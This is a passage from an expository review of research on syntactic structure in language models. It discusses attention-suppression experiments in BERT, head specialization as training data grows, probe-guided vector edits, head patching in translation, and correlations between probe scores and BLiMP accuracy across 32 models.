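Lasting suppression lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points after 100,000 steps and by 13 after 300,000, though the later figures have standard errors of about 5 points. It also made BERT worse at predicting words. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammar may be too strong, since the suppressed models still scored well above 50% and, according to the paper's own conclusion section, BERT eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs.

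The results are also hard to interpret because about half of all dependency links join neighbouring words, so a penalty on attention between linked words is partly a penalty on attention between neighbours. Attention in the suppressed models was less concentrated on nearby words. Nearby words help with prediction for many reasons besides grammar, so losing access to them could by itself lower BLiMP scores. A useful control would be to penalize attention between words that are equally close but not linked. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may act on something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than on syntactic attention itself.

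Their evidence on timing is harder to explain this way. Changing the size or duration of the penalty moved the jump in UAS to different points in training, and BLiMP accuracy still rose after the jump each time.

Rewarding syntactic attention hardly changed BLiMP accuracy and made word prediction much worse. BERT evidently needs some syntactic attention, but forcing more of it helps little.

### Why brief suppression helped

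With the penalty on, the loss had a separate early drop at about 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute it to an alternative strategy that uses words from a wide stretch of text instead of grammatical neighbours. At this point the suppressed models started to get better at predicting a hidden word from long contexts, and later from shorter ones.

The two strategies seem to compete. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, before the alternative strategy took hold, UAS jumped earlier and by more than in ordinary training. When they kept the penalty on for much longer, UAS never jumped. The models were worst when the penalty was removed while the alternative strategy was emerging.

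Chen and colleagues interpret the benefit of brief suppression as simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first and then depend on them too much. However, brief suppression lowered the loss only from 1.77 to 1.75 at 100,000 steps, and the benefit had disappeared by 300,000, so it sped up training without improving the final result.

Syntactic attention also appears suddenly in models that process text from left to right. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found the same order of events in Pythia and in small GPT-2 models, where UAS rose before BLiMP scores improved. They mainly studied how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times. The predictions were usually best at about the time specialized heads appeared, and then got worse.

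Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time to see whether the specialized heads caused the decline. In GPT-2 models with one or two layers, removing the more syntactic heads tended to improve the match with human readers. In Pythia the relation was weak and often reversed. But suppressing the specialized heads during training did reduce the decline. A head can thus affect the network's development differently from how it affects the finished network, so neither experiment is a good substitute for the other.

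### How much text the heads need

In ordinary training, each step adds new text, so the jump in UAS could depend on the number of steps or on the amount of text. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training models repeatedly on fixed collections of text. They used BERT-Small, which has 4 layers with 8 heads each, and collections of 1,000 to 60,000 passages of 128 tokens. For each collection size, they trained five models for 10,000 steps and evaluated each model at the point where it best predicted words in 2,048 other passages.

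UAS rose sharply over a limited range of collection sizes, and prediction of new text changed abruptly in the same range. On small collections, the models began to memorize the passages without ever developing the heads, so training longer didn't make up for having too little text. The four most common relations, which include determiners and subjects, emerged at about the same collection size. Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the heads from appearing, although Catteau and colleagues note that it can affect how much text the heads require. Catteau and colleagues take their overall UAS from the single best head, while Chen and colleagues combine the best heads for different relations, so the two scores aren't comparable.

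Catteau and colleagues also analysed a much simpler attention layer mathematically. In one version, two heads have to find the one informative token among random ones. Part of the signal in that token is the same in every sequence, and another part randomly flips sign. Two identical heads can use only the constant part. To use the other part, one head has to respond to the positive sign and the other to the negative.

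The control parameter is α = N / D, the number of training sequences divided by the number of dimensions in each token's vector. Below a critical α, both heads learn only the constant part. Above it, the heads separate and the error on new sequences falls faster. The derivation assumes a symmetry that Catteau and colleagues support with simulations but don't prove for this case.

The simple layer shows how heads can specialize suddenly even though the data increase gradually, but it doesn't prove that BERT works this way. The BERT experiment also tracked word prediction and UAS rather than grammatical judgements, so it is evidence about when syntactic heads form, not about what they contribute.

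### Changing the tree inside a finished model

A model could need syntactic structure during training but stop using it later. Tucker, Qian and Levy therefore edited the word vectors of trained models in *What if This Modified That?* (2021). They used sentences with two valid parse trees, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if she saw both of them falling, and "was" if "the dog ___ falling" is a separate clause.

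Their method has three steps:

1. Run the sentence through the first *k* layers and record the vectors, z.
2. Choose one of the two trees, p, and adjust the vectors until a probe f reads that tree from them. This means starting from z′ = z and reducing the probe's loss L(f(z′), p) by gradient descent, without changing the probe.
3. Pass z′ through the remaining layers and check whether the prediction now fits the chosen tree.

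In the swaps described earlier, Chen and Chin changed the model's state and measured the effect on the probe's distances. Here the researchers change the distances themselves and see how the model's predictions respond, which tests more directly whether the model uses those distances.

Tucker and colleagues used Hewitt and Manning's linear distance and depth probes, and non-linear distance probes with two and three layers. They tested BERT-large on 243 sentences like the one above and on 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". Filling the blank with an adverb such as "immediately" makes "the vet" the subject of "ran", while filling it with "she" makes "the vet" the object of "scratched".

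Editing vectors with the distance probes changed BERT's predictions in the expected direction on both sets. With the three-layer probe, edits towards the plural tree made "were" and "are" more likely than edits towards the singular tree did, at every layer from 4 to 21. For the adverb sentences, the corresponding effect appeared at layers 5 to 19. The linear distance probe had a weaker effect. Editing with the depth probe produced no consistent change, although that probe also scored well on the treebank.

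The results were different for a BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. In one test, it was given the sentence "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked who was desperate. The answer could be both groups or just the rich men, depending on the tree. The choice of layer affected the model's answer more than the choice of tree did, and no probe had a consistent effect. The edits had worked, since the probe recovered the intended trees from the new vectors. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the question-answering model doesn't use the syntax that the probes detect, though they say the experiment can't prove this.

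All the probes recovered trees accurately from both models, so their scores did not predict that the edits would affect only one model's output. This is the clearest demonstration that probes can find syntactic structure a model does not use.

The positive result for BERT-large is good evidence, with some reservations. The search can alter every vector in the sentence, including the one at the gap, and the strongest effects came from the most flexible probes. It might raise the probability of "were" by changing information about grammatical number that happens to correlate with the chosen tree. This probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the choice in the adverb sentences doesn't depend on number. But each set of sentences follows a single template. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) warns that causal methods that learn from data can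 overfit, so they need testing on other kinds of sentences.

### Patching heads during translation

*Separating Syntax from Language* replaces the activity of heads on one prompt with their activity on another, a technique called patching that needs no probe. The study pairs translation prompts whose target languages have different word orders. For example, one prompt asks for "I saw the green car" in French, where the noun comes before the adjective (*voiture verte*), and the other asks for "I saw the red chair" in Dutch, where the adjective comes first (*rode stoel*). If activity from the Dutch prompt transfers only word order to the French one, the next word should be the adjective *verte*, which is still French and still describes the green car.

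In this example, patching layer 14 of Llama 3 8B had that effect. Patching layer 17 or later also made the next word Dutch (*groene*), and patching layer 19 or later made it describe the chair (*rode*). Word order changed first in eight of the nine combinations of model and construction. But the average effect on word order alone was modest. For noun phrases, the probability of a word like *verte* rose by at most 0.09 in Llama 3, 0.10 in Aya Expanse and 0.02 in mGPT.

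To find the heads responsible, the study patched one head at a time and divided the word's resulting probability by the average for all heads in that layer. The top heads in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse reached ratios of about 3 to 5. A high ratio can still mean a small effect. If patching gives *verte* a probability of 1% for the average head and 4% for the top head, the ratio is 4, but the model will almost always produce something else.

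A second test checked whether these heads respond to word order or to particular languages. It replaced a head's activity during translation into French with its average activity for another language. Like French, Vietnamese puts the noun before the adjective, while German puts the adjective first. Predictions changed more when the word orders differed, and they shifted little towards the other language's vocabulary. The effect was small, and in Llama 3 and Aya Expanse it was absent when the original target language was German.

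These experiments show that single heads can influence word order. They measured the next word, not whole translations, so they don't show that one head can restructure a sentence. They also didn't involve parse trees or distances between vectors. The heads could control whether a noun or an adjective comes next without using anything like the tree that a structural probe finds.

### Comparing 32 models

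If models rely on the trees that probes find, models with more readable trees might be expected to have better grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including 21 that process text from left to right. They trained three probes on the Penn Treebank: the structural probe, its orthogonal version, and a probe that predicts each word's governor. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and fitted a straight line across the models:

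BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · (probe score) + error

They also trained a control probe on a task unrelated to syntax, which was to recover the distance between the GloVe vectors of two words with the same part of speech. GloVe is an older set of context-free word vectors. The control was meant to detect whether better representations in general raised both probe scores and BLiMP accuracy.

The table gives the slope β₁ and its p-value, the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relation. The p-values for individual phenomena are corrected for testing 13 of them. The control probe's score is a correlation, so its slopes aren't comparable with the others.

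| Probe | All of BLiMP | Reflexives and other anaphors | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 (p = 0.117) | 0.165 (p = 0.019) | −0.108 (p = 1.0) |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 (p = 0.157) | 0.173 (p = 0.002) | −0.119 (p = 1.0) |
| Governor | 0.000 (p = 0.998) | 0.102 (p = 1.0) | −0.205 (p = 1.0) |
| Control | 0.127 (p = 0.165) | 0.025 (p = 1.0) | −0.343 (p = 0.178) |

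None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. Models with a structural-probe UUAS 10 points higher scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average, and the control probe predicted BLiMP almost as well. The slopes were negative for subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect parse trees to help.

The exception was anaphor agreement, as in "These patients do respect themselves", which both structural probes predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this result is probably spurious, because the control probe also predicted one phenomenon, irregular word forms (p = 0.009), that it should have had little connection to. That is a reason to be cautious about isolated correlations, but it doesn't explain this one. The control probe did not predict anaphor agreement, and the structural probe's relation to anaphor agreement remained significant when the control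 probe was included in the analysis.

### Links that should decide the answer

Many links in a whole tree don't matter for a particular pair of sentences, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at single decisive links. To choose between "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina", a model has to connect the verb with "prints". They checked whether the structural probe found the decisive link and whether the model chose the right sentence, then counted how often both succeeded or both failed. They used four difficult BLiMP sets, two on agreement and two on sentences in which a word like "what" is the object of a later verb.

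In three of the four sets, the match was between 40% and 60% for most models. In many cases, that is about what one would expect if the probe's results and the model's results were unrelated. For example, if the probe finds the decisive link in half the sentences, the expected match is 50% regardless of the model's accuracy.

But the match also depends on how hard each task is. If the probe finds 90% of the links and the model gets only 50% of the pairs right, the match can't exceed 60%, even if the probe finds the link in every sentence that the model gets right. A measure that corrects for differences in difficulty would be more informative.

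The agreement sentences pose a further problem for left-to-right models. Such a model assigns probabilities to "aggravate" and "aggravates" when it has read only as far as "vase". The probe tests for a link between "prints" and the verb's vector, which the model computes afterwards. That link could be missing even if the model had correctly identified the subject when it chose the verb form. Probing the state just before the verb would be a better test.

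Agarwal and colleagues also compared sentences within each model. If readable trees help a model, UUAS should be higher for the pairs it gets right than for those it gets wrong. This difference was statistically significant for at least five of the 32 models in only 8 of the 67 BLiMP sets.

### A narrow range of scores

The structural probe's p-value of 0.117 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between UUAS and BLiMP accuracy. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with no relation and also with a fairly strong one. The true uncertainty is greater because several models belong to the same family and aren't independent. A study of this size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation were about 0.48 or higher.

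The range of BLiMP scores makes detection harder. The models in the study are finished products that mostly do well on BLiMP, and Agarwal and colleagues themselves note that the scores are too close together for the governor probe to predict much. A standard formula shows how a narrow range weakens a correlation *r*:

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

*u* is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the wider one. If the correlation across good and bad models were 0.6, and the models in the study had half the spread, the expected correlation would be only 0.35, which a study of 32 models would probably be too small to detect.

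A narrow range could well hide an overall relation, but it can't easily explain all the results. Scores on the difficult BLiMP sets varied widely between models, yet the decisive links still matched poorly. The comparison of sentences within each model doesn't depend on differences between models. A finished model's probe score is therefore unlikely to be a useful guide to its grammar, even if the two are weakly related.

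### Needed for learning, but a poor predictor

Chen and colleagues found a similar lack of correlation for attention. Across 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and training data order, UAS was not significantly related to BLiMP accuracy or word prediction. Yet suppressing syntactic attention during training clearly damaged both.

The two findings are compatible if learning grammar requires a certain amount of syntactic attention but benefits little from more. Suppose, for illustration, that BERT needs a UAS of 40 to learn agreement. A penalty that keeps UAS at 20 will prevent it from learning agreement, while fully trained copies with scores of 45, 50 and 55 will all have learned it equally well. Differences in their BLiMP accuracy will come from other things, such as how well they handle rare words. Chen and colleagues found some support for a threshold.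 When they rewarded syntactic attention, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before UAS had levelled off.

A model may also need the structure early in training and later replace it. Chen and colleagues compare such a structure to the human tailbone. It could remain visible in the finished model after it had stopped serving its original purpose, and removing it might even do damage because other parts of the network had developed around it. Their experiments can't distinguish this possibility from a threshold, because the penalty on syntactic attention applied from the start of training. Introducing the penalty only after BERT had learned grammar would help separate the two.

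Models trained from different random starting weights are fairly similar, so the scores in the comparison of 25 copies also cover a narrow range. Adding partly trained models would widen the range of both scores, but nearly everything about a model improves during training, so UAS and BLiMP accuracy would be correlated even if neither depended on the other.
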